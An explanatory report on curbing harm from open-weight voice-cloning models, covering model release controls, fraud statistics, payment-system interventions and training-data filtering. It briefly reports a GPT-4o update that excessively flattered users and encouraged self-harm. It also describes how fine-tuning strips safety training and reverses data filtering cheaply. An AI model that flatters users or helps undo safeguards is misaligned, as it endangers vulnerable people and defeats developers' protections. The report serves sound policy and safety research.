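# Limiting harm from open-weight AI models after their capabilities have spread

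## Open-weight models, voice cloning and the limits of recall

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. Voice cloning uses a short recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. Several recent open-weight models can clone voices on a home computer, so a fraudster who wants to telephone a woman in her grandson's voice and ask for money doesn't need an account with any AI company. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The practical question is which controls still reduce harm once a capability has spread, and how much they burden the people who use it honestly. Voice-cloning fraud is a good case to study because it usually requires a telephone call and a payment, and telephone companies and banks can act on those even when the model's developer can't.

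### Weights and copies

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that they capture what the model has learned by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. To run the model, a user needs only the weights, ordinary software and a computer. The files can be quite small. The programmer Simon Willison gives sizes of 4.54 and 2.52 gigabytes, about the size of a film file, for two versions of Qwen3-TTS, a family of voice models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

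Developers often call such a release "open source", though many withhold the training data and some of the code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because fraudsters don't need to rebuild the model to use it.

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the company can therefore check who its users are, limit how much they generate and block them at any time. Someone who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer nothing, so the developer has no requests to inspect and no account to close. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users of a downloaded copy can also switch off any filter outside the model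 and undo its safety training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem of recall with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI deleted the original files, every existing copy would still work, and anyone with a copy could upload it somewhere else. Casper and colleagues grant, however, that ending service can make a model much less accessible.

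Copies also change as they spread. Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, offers the smaller of its voice-cloning models on Hugging Face, the main site for open models. The model's page showed 534,049 downloads in a month, 19 fine-tuned versions and 29 compressed ones. An independent programmer has also compressed *Breeze TTS 2*, a Resonia voice model from August 2026 whose licence prohibits unauthorised cloning, impersonation and fraud. The compressed version, *Breeze-TTS-2 GGUF*, repeats the licence and leaves it to each downloader to obtain the speaker's consent. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

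Hardware still prevents some people from running the largest language models, but it is almost no barrier to running voice models. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access, meaning whether people have the resources and skill to use what a developer has released. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing $200,000 or more upfront.

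### How a model copies a voice

*Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral AI that clones a voice from a recording of 3 to 30 seconds. An encoder, a network that compresses sound into a code, cuts the recording into 80-millisecond frames and represents each frame with 37 whole numbers, called tokens. Three seconds of speech become roughly 1,400 tokens. One token in each frame stands mainly for what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 for how it sounds.

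Those tokens are the model's representation of the speaker. The software adds the new text after them, also as tokens, and feeds the whole sequence to a language model like those that power chatbots. For each successive frame of speech, the language model predicts the content token and a smaller network fills in the 36 sound tokens, until the language model predicts that the speech is over. A decoder then turns the tokens into an audible waveform.

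A user can clone a person's voice without training the model on that person. Mistral AI trained the model on examples with three parts: a voice reference, a transcript, and a recording of someone speaking that transcript. The training adjusted the weights until the model could produce the recording from the reference and the transcript. After enough examples, the model could also clone voices that were not in its training data, which researchers call zero-shot cloning. A voicemail greeting is long enough to serve as the reference.

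Other models can represent the speaker more compactly. Users of Qwen3-TTS can have the model reduce the recording to a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises how the person sounds, or give it the recording with its transcript and have it continue in the same voice. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* that the recording with transcript better preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. But when Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) independently compared the two methods in *Beyond the Benchmark*, using audiobook speech, meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio, the embedding came closer to the real speaker's prosody on all four. The recording with transcript reproduced the tone of the voice better when the audio was clean.

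A long pause before each answer would sound odd on a telephone call. Hu and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen model delivers its first packet of sound after 97 milliseconds.

### The open voice models of 2025 and 2026

The developers' own pages list modest requirements for voice cloning. Kyutai, a Paris laboratory, presents two models on its *Text-to-speech* page, and the newer one, Pocket TTS, runs in real time on a computer's ordinary processor. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* documentation says the model uses two processor cores and produces speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air. Harvey (2026), in *Meet Pocket TTS*, says it needs a five-second recording to clone a voice. Most of the other models run on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip found in gaming computers. Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* page specifies one GPU with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

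| Model | Developer and release | Parameters | Recording | Hardware | Does the public copy clone new voices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS 1.6B | Kyutai, July 2025 | 1.6 billion | 10 seconds | GPU | No, supplied voices only |
| Pocket TTS | Kyutai, January 2026 | 0.1 billion | 5 seconds | Laptop processor | Yes |
| Qwen3-TTS | Qwen, January 2026 | 0.6 or 1.7 billion | 3 seconds | GPU | Yes |
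| Voxtral TTS | Mistral AI, March 2026 | 4 billion | 3 seconds | GPU, 16 GB | No, supplied voices only |

Two more cloning models followed within months. OpenBMB's *VoxCPM2*, from April 2026, has 2 billion parameters and generates speech in 30 languages. Breeze TTS 2 has 3 billion parameters and fits on a 12-gigabyte GPU, according to *Best Open Source Self-Hosted Text-to-Speech Models in 2026* (2026), a survey by the software company Pinggy.

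The two "No" entries in the table are deliberate. Kyutai (2025) withheld its first model's cloning ability "to prevent abuse", publishing ready-made representations of several hundred voices but not the network that creates new ones. Kyutai had considered adding a watermark, an inaudible mark that identifies speech as synthetic, but rejected the idea partly because users of an open model can easily turn watermarking off. Mistral AI imposed a similar limit. The *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* guide for vLLM, a program for running AI models, states that the public files lack the encoder, so an attempt to supply a new voice ends in an error message. NVIDIA also describes its open Magpie model as not intended for zero-shot cloning.

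These are release controls, which a developer applies to a model before or while making it available. Each one covers only one model. Six months after Kyutai withheld cloning from its first model, it published Pocket TTS, which copies the voice in any audio sample on the user's own machine. Kyutai's terms prohibit fraudulent calls. Its documentation links to versions of the software by eight programmers, one of which runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

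Withholding Qwen3-TTS might have made a small difference. On the automatic measures of Baroudi and colleagues, an older open model, Chatterbox, scored almost as well on average (31.9 out of 100, against 33 to 34 for Qwen3-TTS), but their three listeners mistook Qwen's clones of meeting speech for the real recording three to four times as often as Chatterbox's. Without Qwen3-TTS, fraudsters could still have cloned voices, though less convincingly for a while. Voice cloning had already diffused, meaning that it had reached so many independent users that no single actor could withdraw it.

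Most of what people build with these models is harmless or beneficial. The projects that Kyutai lists for Pocket TTS include a screen reader for web pages, an audiobook maker and an accessibility tool for games. In February 2026, Kyutai published an online demonstration of Invincible Voice, a communication assistant for people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away speech. Any control that makes synthetic speech harder to obtain or use may also affect these uses.

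### Where a control can still act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm from an AI system along a chain of five steps and places a type of intervention just before each. Here is the chain for a cloned voice.

| Step | In a voice-cloning fraud | Intervention just before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A laboratory trains a model that can copy any voice | Development: the laboratory trains it on a fixed set of voices instead |
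| Diffusion | The laboratory publishes the weights and others copy them | Diffusion: the laboratory offers cloning only on its own servers, to customers it can identify |
| Use | A fraudster clones a grandson's voice and rings his grandmother | Avoidance: telephone companies stop the fraudster from displaying the grandson's number |
| Initial harm | The grandmother believes the caller and sends the money | Defence: her bank holds the payment while she checks the story |
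| Impact | The money vanishes through other accounts and she bears the loss | Remedy: the bank refunds her |

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying" for interventions that affect how AI capabilities are developed or spread. These include release controls, as well as hosting controls, which act through the sites and services that distribute models or run them for users. Avoidance, defence and remedy together make up adaptation, which reduces the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. These measures are also called downstream controls because they act on a step after the model, such as the call, the payment or the loss. Bernardi and colleagues compare the division to climate policy, in which governments both cut emissions and build for a warmer climate.

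Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mainly because capability-modifying measures get harder to apply as development gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, on one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. To hold back a given capability, a regulator would have to supervise ever smaller actors, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. Their figures concern language models, but the argument looks stronger for voice cloning, which a model with 100 million parameters can do.

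Bernardi and colleagues also describe a use-misuse tradeoff. Restricting a capability takes it away from honest users as well as criminals. Adaptation can be better targeted, but it also burdens honest people. A bank that holds suspicious payments, for example, will delay some customers who are paying a builder or buying a car. Bernardi and colleagues offer the chain as a way to find candidate measures, and don't claim that any particular measure works. They say that anyone judging a candidate must consider its cost-effectiveness and its effect on beneficial activity.

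The steps are less separate in practice than in a table. Diffusion is a matter of degree, so even after a cloning model has spread, a hosting site that removes it can keep it from some people who would not look elsewhere. The later steps also depend on what the analyst counts as the initial harm. If it is the grandmother's false belief and not her payment, the bank's hold becomes a remedy. A measure that takes effect late in the chain can also change what people do earlier. Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties as avoidance because the prospect of punishment deters the act. A refund rule can work similarly, because a bank that expects to pay for the grandmother's loss has a reason to stop the transfer.

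## Measuring what the tool adds and finding where the harm can be stopped

Before choosing a control, a government or company has to find out how much harm the tool adds and where someone could stop it. Both are hard to do. Fraudsters phoned victims under false names long before they could clone a voice, and official statistics rarely record which tools they used.

### How far the capability has spread

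The number of copies matters less than the number of independent suppliers. Download counts are a poor guide because they can include repeat downloads and they omit copies shared privately. Four developers published cloning models between January and August 2026, so if one withdrew its model, the other three would still be available. Hardware hardly limits the spread either, since an ordinary laptop can run these models.

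Companies also sell voice cloning as an online service, and a fraudster who can use such a service gains less from an open model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* against assuming that closed services are safe, because users can sometimes get around their safeguards.

The remaining measurement is the lag between closed and open models. If an open model matches the best closed one six months later, withholding the closed model's weights prevents at most six months of extra harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore reserves the most intensive testing for open releases that are more capable than any closed model. The lag probably matters less for telephone fraud than on a benchmark, because a cloned voice only has to convince one worried listener for a few minutes over the phone.

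### The marginal-risk test

Widespread availability doesn't show that a tool causes much additional harm. Kapoor and colleagues propose a test of marginal risk, the risk that open models add compared with closed models, older technology or another baseline. The test has six steps, illustrated here with voice-cloning fraud.

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here, someone with a laptop and a short recording rings a grandmother in her grandson's voice and asks for money.
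2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters already rang people and pretended to be relatives, police officers or bank staff in their own voices.
3. Establish the existing defences. Some banks question unusual payments, and some grandmothers ring their grandsons back.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Open models might make victims more likely to believe the caller, or let fraudsters make more calls.
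5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, with new measures or better versions of old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly the models will improve and how fraudsters will adapt.

The second and third steps can change the answer. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that appears to come from someone the victim trusts. Email filters can catch such a message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes better phishing emails may add little harm. A bank's check on a suspicious payment likewise doesn't depend on how the fraudster produced the voice.

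Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the risk analyses incomplete. One of the six, a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone that covered voice cloning, identified the threat clearly but made little direct comparison with closed models or other technology. The study that met every step concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It included a baseline, which showed that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. No comparable baseline exists for cloned voices in telephone fraud. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but it is not enough to show that open models increased the risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically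 with such baselines.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to two other misuses. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Open models let people without technical skill produce images of a specific person, and the models ran on so many ordinary devices that nobody could stop their spread. Voice cloning resembles the image case in both respects, but a fraudulent call costs the victim nothing until she pays, whereas a fake image does its damage as soon as people see it.

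Much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from the choice of baseline. One more voice-cloning model adds almost no risk to a world that already has Pocket TTS and Qwen3-TTS, but all the models together might add a great deal compared with a world without voice cloning. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs the comparison with existing models, while a bank deciding how much to spend on payment checks needs to know the harm from all the models and from fraudsters who don't use AI.

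Judging releases one at a time also has a weakness. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every developer can correctly say that its own release added little, even when ten such releases have added a lot. To notice the total, someone would have to compare the newest model with what was available at a fixed earlier date. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test has other limits. It doesn't weigh the harm against the benefits of an open release, it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't make the developers, websites and other companies involved coordinate.

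### What the fraud statistics count

Official fraud data is the obvious source for the fourth step. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public, included a section on AI for the first time in its report on 2025. *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*, an article on the trade site PPC Land, reports 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, out of a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. The AI-related complaints made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses.

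Only a fraction of the $893 million can involve cloned voices. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million came from investment scams, which leaves about $261 million for all other AI-related fraud. The FBI announcement in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* mentions voice clones alongside fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos of public figures or loved ones. A victim of any of these might mention AI in a complaint. Some investment scams may also have used cloned voices, so $261 million isn't an upper limit for voice cloning.

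The marginal harm from AI-enabled fraud could be larger or smaller than the FBI's total of $893 million for 2025. The FBI says that the total may be an understatement, and the security site SecureWorld (2026), in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". That is plausible for losses in which a fraudster used AI, because many victims never report the crime and those fooled by a voice clone may never learn that it was one. But some of the victims counted would have lost their money to a fraudster without AI, and some may have blamed AI for a voice that was merely a good imitation.

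Most other fraud statistics are grouped by the story the fraudster told. IC3's list of the ten costliest crime types in 2025 runs from investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, to credit card and cheque fraud, at $282 million, and has no entry for AI. Investment scams were also the largest category recorded by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, at $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. A scam counts as an investment scam whether the fraudster used an AI clone of a celebrity, a real salesman or a printed leaflet.

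Britain has detailed figures for authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making a bank transfer. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts the losses for 2025 at £576.4 million across 248,070 cases. It sorts the cases into eight types, none of which is specific to AI or voice cloning. A case in which a finance clerk obeys a clone of the company's chief executive counts as CEO fraud, a category with 197 cases and £5.6 million in losses. The grandmother's case is harder to classify, because UK Finance describes the closest category, "impersonation: other", as criminals claiming to represent an organisation, such as a utility company or a government department.

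UK Finance counts cases by account, not by person, and only when somebody lost money. Because the figures leave out calls that fooled nobody, an analyst can't use them to work out how often calls succeed, which a convincing voice might change. UK Finance also has data on where scams began. Telecommunications accounted for 17% of cases and 28% of losses in 2025, but this information comes from victims, who don't always know how the fraudster first reached them. Nobody could establish the origin of a further 24% of losses, up from 4% in 2022.

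Existing risk is easier to document. In 2021, before any of the voice models described above existed, British banks recorded 29,406 cases in which fraudsters had posed as police or bank staff. Fraudsters could therefore deceive people by telephone on a large scale without cloning anyone's voice. In 2025, when cloning software was free to download, banks recorded 6,016 cases. The decline doesn't prove that cloned voices are harmless, because banks strengthened their defences over the same period and customers usually don't know a bank clerk's voice anyway.

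To get better data, a bank could ask every customer who paid after a phone call whether they recognised the voice, then contact the person they thought they had heard. That would separate calls in a familiar voice from calls by strangers. If the bank also asked customers who had refused to pay, it could estimate whether a familiar voice made payment more likely. It would still need a recording of the call to distinguish a cloned voice from a human mimic.

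### From the recording to the money

Anyone looking for a place to intervene can start with what the fraudster needs at each stage. This map covers the stages from obtaining the voice to spending the money.

| Stage | What the fraudster needs | Who could interrupt it | How easily the fraudster could find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A few seconds of the grandson's speech | The grandson, or a site that hosts his videos | Easily, from a voicemail greeting or another video |
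| Call | A telephone line or messaging account, and the grandmother's number | Telephone companies and messaging services | Fairly easily, if some companies don't check their customers |
| Belief | A voice and a story that she trusts | The grandmother and her family | Easily, with a different story |
| Payment | A way for her to send the money | Her bank | With more difficulty, if she is used to paying in one way |
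| Mule account | A bank account that can receive it, usually in someone else's name | The receiving bank | At some cost, because each account takes time or money to obtain |
| Withdrawal | Cash, cryptocurrency or a transfer abroad | The receiving bank or a cryptocurrency exchange | It depends on how quickly the bank or exchange acts |

A good intervention point meets five conditions. Fraudsters need it to complete the crime and have only poor substitutes for it. Few enough firms operate it that a regulator can deal with them all, and the law reaches those firms. A control there places little burden on legitimate users.

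The recording fails most of these tests. A fraudster needs a recording, but people leave their voices in too many places for anyone to guard, and they would lose a lot if they stopped. Payment does better. According to UK Finance, 80% of APP losses in 2025 went through Faster Payments, the system British banks use for near-instant transfers. UK law can regulate the banks that use it. Another 12% went directly abroad, and for those payments British rules cover only the sending bank. Payment does worst on the last test, because honest customers rely on fast transfers too.

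### Testing the idea on spam

Researchers first tried this kind of analysis on spam that advertised cheap drugs, fake watches and pirated software. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months of 2010 and traced who provided the sellers' domain names, web hosting and payment services. They also bought goods from the sellers and obtained card transaction records for 76 of the purchases. These records identified the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments for the seller.

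Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Levchenko and colleagues weighted this figure by spam volume and assumed that every site in a sales programme used the same bank, as nearly all their test purchases indicated. Domain registration was also concentrated, and a single Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a seller who lost a domain could buy another for as little as a dollar from one of about 900 registrars, and hosting was also cheap and easy to replace. Replacing a bank was harder, because a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Over another four months of test purchases, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

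"Click Trajectories" (2011) concluded that defenders should compare services by what each would cost the seller to replace and how much income the seller would lose in the meantime. It suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers, though this approach was still a hypothesis at the time.

Card networks and the owners of copied brands soon provided a test. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes for drugs and software over two years. They placed 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints against sellers' merchant accounts. When a brand owner complained, the card network identified the seller's acquiring bank and could fine the bank if it kept the seller as a customer.

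The researchers looked at what happened to the next order after a merchant account fell out of use.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. This was expensive because banks often held back part of a seller's income as security, in many cases more than $1 million, and a seller who left under pressure would probably lose it. The evidence that complaints stopped sales is much weaker. The difference between 18% and 21% is small, and for drugs the share without another successful purchase was lower after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). Software was the exception, at 38% after a complaint and 18% without one, but the 38% is only six of 16 accounts. This was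 also not a randomised experiment, and some sellers had learned to spot and refuse test purchases.

McCoy and colleagues had other evidence for software, where one large manufacturer had pursued every programme and complained about each new account. In late November 2011, the operators of one programme told their advertisers that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A participant in an underground forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. The campaign against drug sellers was less thorough and had less effect. McCoy and colleagues concluded that occasional complaints raise a seller's costs but closing the business takes persistence.

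The surviving sellers adapted. At the start of the study, almost 90% of drug sales carried the correct code for pharmacies. After Visa tightened its rules on those codes, sellers disguised transactions as groceries or cosmetics, and in the last two months nearly 70% had the wrong code. Two programmes selling pirated software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products while continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' products. Some drug sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, but this drove off real customers too. One advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but by all accounts neither worked.

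*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) later examined payment pressure on services that knock websites offline for a fee and found that it limited what the criminals could do.

The result for these businesses applies only partly to voice-cloning fraud. A spam seller needed a stable merchant account that could accept cards from thousands of willing customers. A telephone fraudster may need an account only long enough to receive one transfer and move the money on. Such accounts are also plentiful. In 2025, banks disrupted 12,438 money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts, according to UK Finance's intelligence unit. A regulator could not cut off most of the fraud by pressuring any three banks, but the payment system itself is still concentrated, as are the banks that send and receive money on it.

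### Can a control make the fraud unprofitable?

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, in *Spamalytics*, point out that the economics of spam depend on the conversion rate, the probability that an unsolicited message ends in a sale. The same reasoning applies to a fraudster's calls:

profit per call = (chance of a successful payment × average payment) − cost of the call

In a hypothetical campaign, one call in 2,000 succeeds and the average victim loses £2,000, so the campaign earns £1.00 a call. If each call costs £0.60, mostly in wages, the profit is £0.40. If banks then stop half of the successful payments, revenue falls to £0.50 a call and the gang loses £0.10 on each one, so it gives up.

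If AI cuts the cost to £0.05, the same control no longer deters anyone. The gang makes £0.45 a call, more than it made before AI with no control. To make the calls unprofitable, banks would have to reduce the revenue by more than 95%. But stopping half of the payments still halves what victims lose from a given number of calls, from £100,000 to £50,000 on 100,000 calls. A control can therefore be well worth having even if no fraudster stops calling.

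The fall in cost depends on software holding the conversation. A cloned voice alone saves little, because a person still has to do the talking on each call, and finding a recording of the right relative takes extra work. Cloning is more likely to affect a call's chance of success than its cost.

Cheaper calls can also lead the gang to ring more people. Suppose another 100,000 people, beyond those in the first campaign, are less likely to pay and would bring in only £0.40 a call. They are worth ringing at £0.05 a call but not at £0.60. In the table, the gang rings everyone who is worth the cost, and a second control, a telephone measure, adds £0.20 to the cost of each call.

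| Situation | Cost per call | People worth ringing | Victims' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £0.60 | 100,000 | £100,000 |
| Before AI, half of payments stopped | £0.60 | 0 | £0 |
| With AI | £0.05 | 200,000 | £140,000 |
| With AI, half of payments stopped | £0.05 | 200,000 | £70,000 |
| With AI, dearer calls | £0.25 | 200,000 | £140,000 |
| With AI, dearer calls and half of payments stopped | £0.25 | 100,000 | £50,000 |

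Making calls more expensive achieves nothing by itself, because even the less promising people bring in more than £0.25. If banks also stop half of the payments, those people bring in only £0.20, and the gang no longer calls them. Someone who tested the telephone measure alone would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

The marginal harm of AI also depends on the defences. Without payment checks, AI raises losses by £40,000, from £100,000 to £140,000. With them, it raises losses by £70,000, from zero, because the checks completely stopped the old campaign.

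A gang might respond to the payment checks by ringing more people. If it can find twice as many equally promising victims, the benefit of stopping half of the payments disappears. In general, the benefit of a control that stops a fraction *k* of payments disappears when the number of calls is multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*), which is ten for a control that stops 90%. With half of the payments stopped, the gang would make an average profit of £0.45 per call, so it would need about 211,000 calls to keep the £95,000 profit from its original 100,000 cheap calls. Its victims would then lose about £106,000, slightly more than with no control.

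A gang that wants as much profit as possible has less reason to react this way, because it would already have been making every profitable call. It can expand only if something else was holding it back. If that was a shortage of mule accounts, stopping payments before they arrive leaves those accounts free to receive other victims' money, and the gang can make more calls until it has filled them. In that case, closing the accounts would reduce losses more reliably.

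British card fraud shows that a higher volume of crime can offset smaller losses per case. UK Finance recorded 1.8 million cases in 2016 and 3.8 million in 2025. The average loss per case fell from about £339 to £158, partly because banks had introduced extra checks such as one-time passcodes. Total losses hardly changed, falling from £618 million to £595 million. People used their cards much more by 2025, and fraud as a share of card spending fell by about a third, so the checks may well have prevented a large increase.

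## Deciding what release and hosting controls can still achieve

A developer or regulator who wants to limit misuse at its source has to decide what to do about three things: models that people have already copied, the next and more capable model, and the websites that make models easy to find and use. A control that is useless for one may work for another. For example, nobody can recall a copied model, but its developer can still withhold the next one. People arguing about open-weight AI often treat these three decisions as one.

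### Models that people have already copied

Microsoft tried to withdraw a voice model in 2025. According to Microsoft's project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August. The model could turn a script into 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and imitate a voice from a sample. Microsoft removed the code on 5 September because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". An early notice from Microsoft (2025) called the removal temporary, but the company has since released other VibeVoice models without restoring the code.

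Other people had eleven days to copy the project. By 4 September programmers had put a backup of the code online, and their version now lets users fine-tune the model on a new voice. Others re-uploaded a larger model from the same family. Hugging Face now also hosts it as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, in a format that works with a widely used software library. Microsoft withdrew only part of the project. It still offers the smaller model on its Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, and the project page links to it but marks the online trial as disabled.

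The withdrawal may have put off people who wanted official code and instructions. Anyone more determined could still get the model, and other open models could already clone voices.

Microsoft had more control over its next voice model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025. To limit deepfakes, Microsoft supplies the model's voices only in a ready-made numerical form, and anyone who wants a custom voice has to contact the team. Unlike the September withdrawal, this restriction took effect before anyone outside the company had a copy. Kyutai had restricted its first model in much the same way five months earlier.

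### Filtering what the next model learns

Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or trying to suppress what it knows. Fine-tuning quickly undoes most of these safeguards. Tamper-resistant training aims to prevent that. In one version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks work less well. Inventors of such methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But when other researchers tested them, even the best resisted fine-tuning for only several hundred steps, or rounds of adjustment to the weights, according to Casper and colleagues. The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

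Data filtering starts earlier, when the developer removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon, and tested the models with fairly harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

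The filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched the training data for them. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further review. A second, smaller model could then read the rest and keep the harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter used the second stage in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. They then trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

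The models' knowledge was hard to measure with the standard multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering hardly changed the models' scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning.

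The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles weakened the added safeguards, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

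The one clear weakness of filtering was that filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the abstract by scrambling their internal processing of dangerous material. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right abstract could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

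#### How much would it cost to undo?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suggest that the real obstacle may be getting good data, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Later work supports their caution about computing costs. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard with less than $100 of computing. They also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and barely affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the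 missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Larger models cost more to restore, which is mildly encouraging, but the sums are still small.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as a model trained without filtering.

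| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then suppression after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by 20. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of such a model's training text, and medical text is easy to find. These counts also can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that study used larger models and tested them with exam questions. The trend matters most for policy, because suppression might become a serious obstacle in large models if its advantage kept growing with size. However, Glarou and Jaggi only tested models up to about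 one billion parameters.

#### Why speech is different

Filtering training data doesn't suit every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. A propensity, such as a willingness to write abuse, doesn't depend on precise facts. They tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. Casper and colleagues add that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole field of science, but not a niche topic within one.

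Voice cloning is an even worse candidate for data filtering because it is a general skill, with no distinct set of dangerous recordings to remove. The audiobooks that teach a model to copy a narrator also teach it to impersonate a victim's grandson, so a developer who removed everything useful to a fraudster would have nothing left to train on. An attacker could also restore the skill without a $200,000 dataset, because transcribed recordings of ordinary speech are plentiful.

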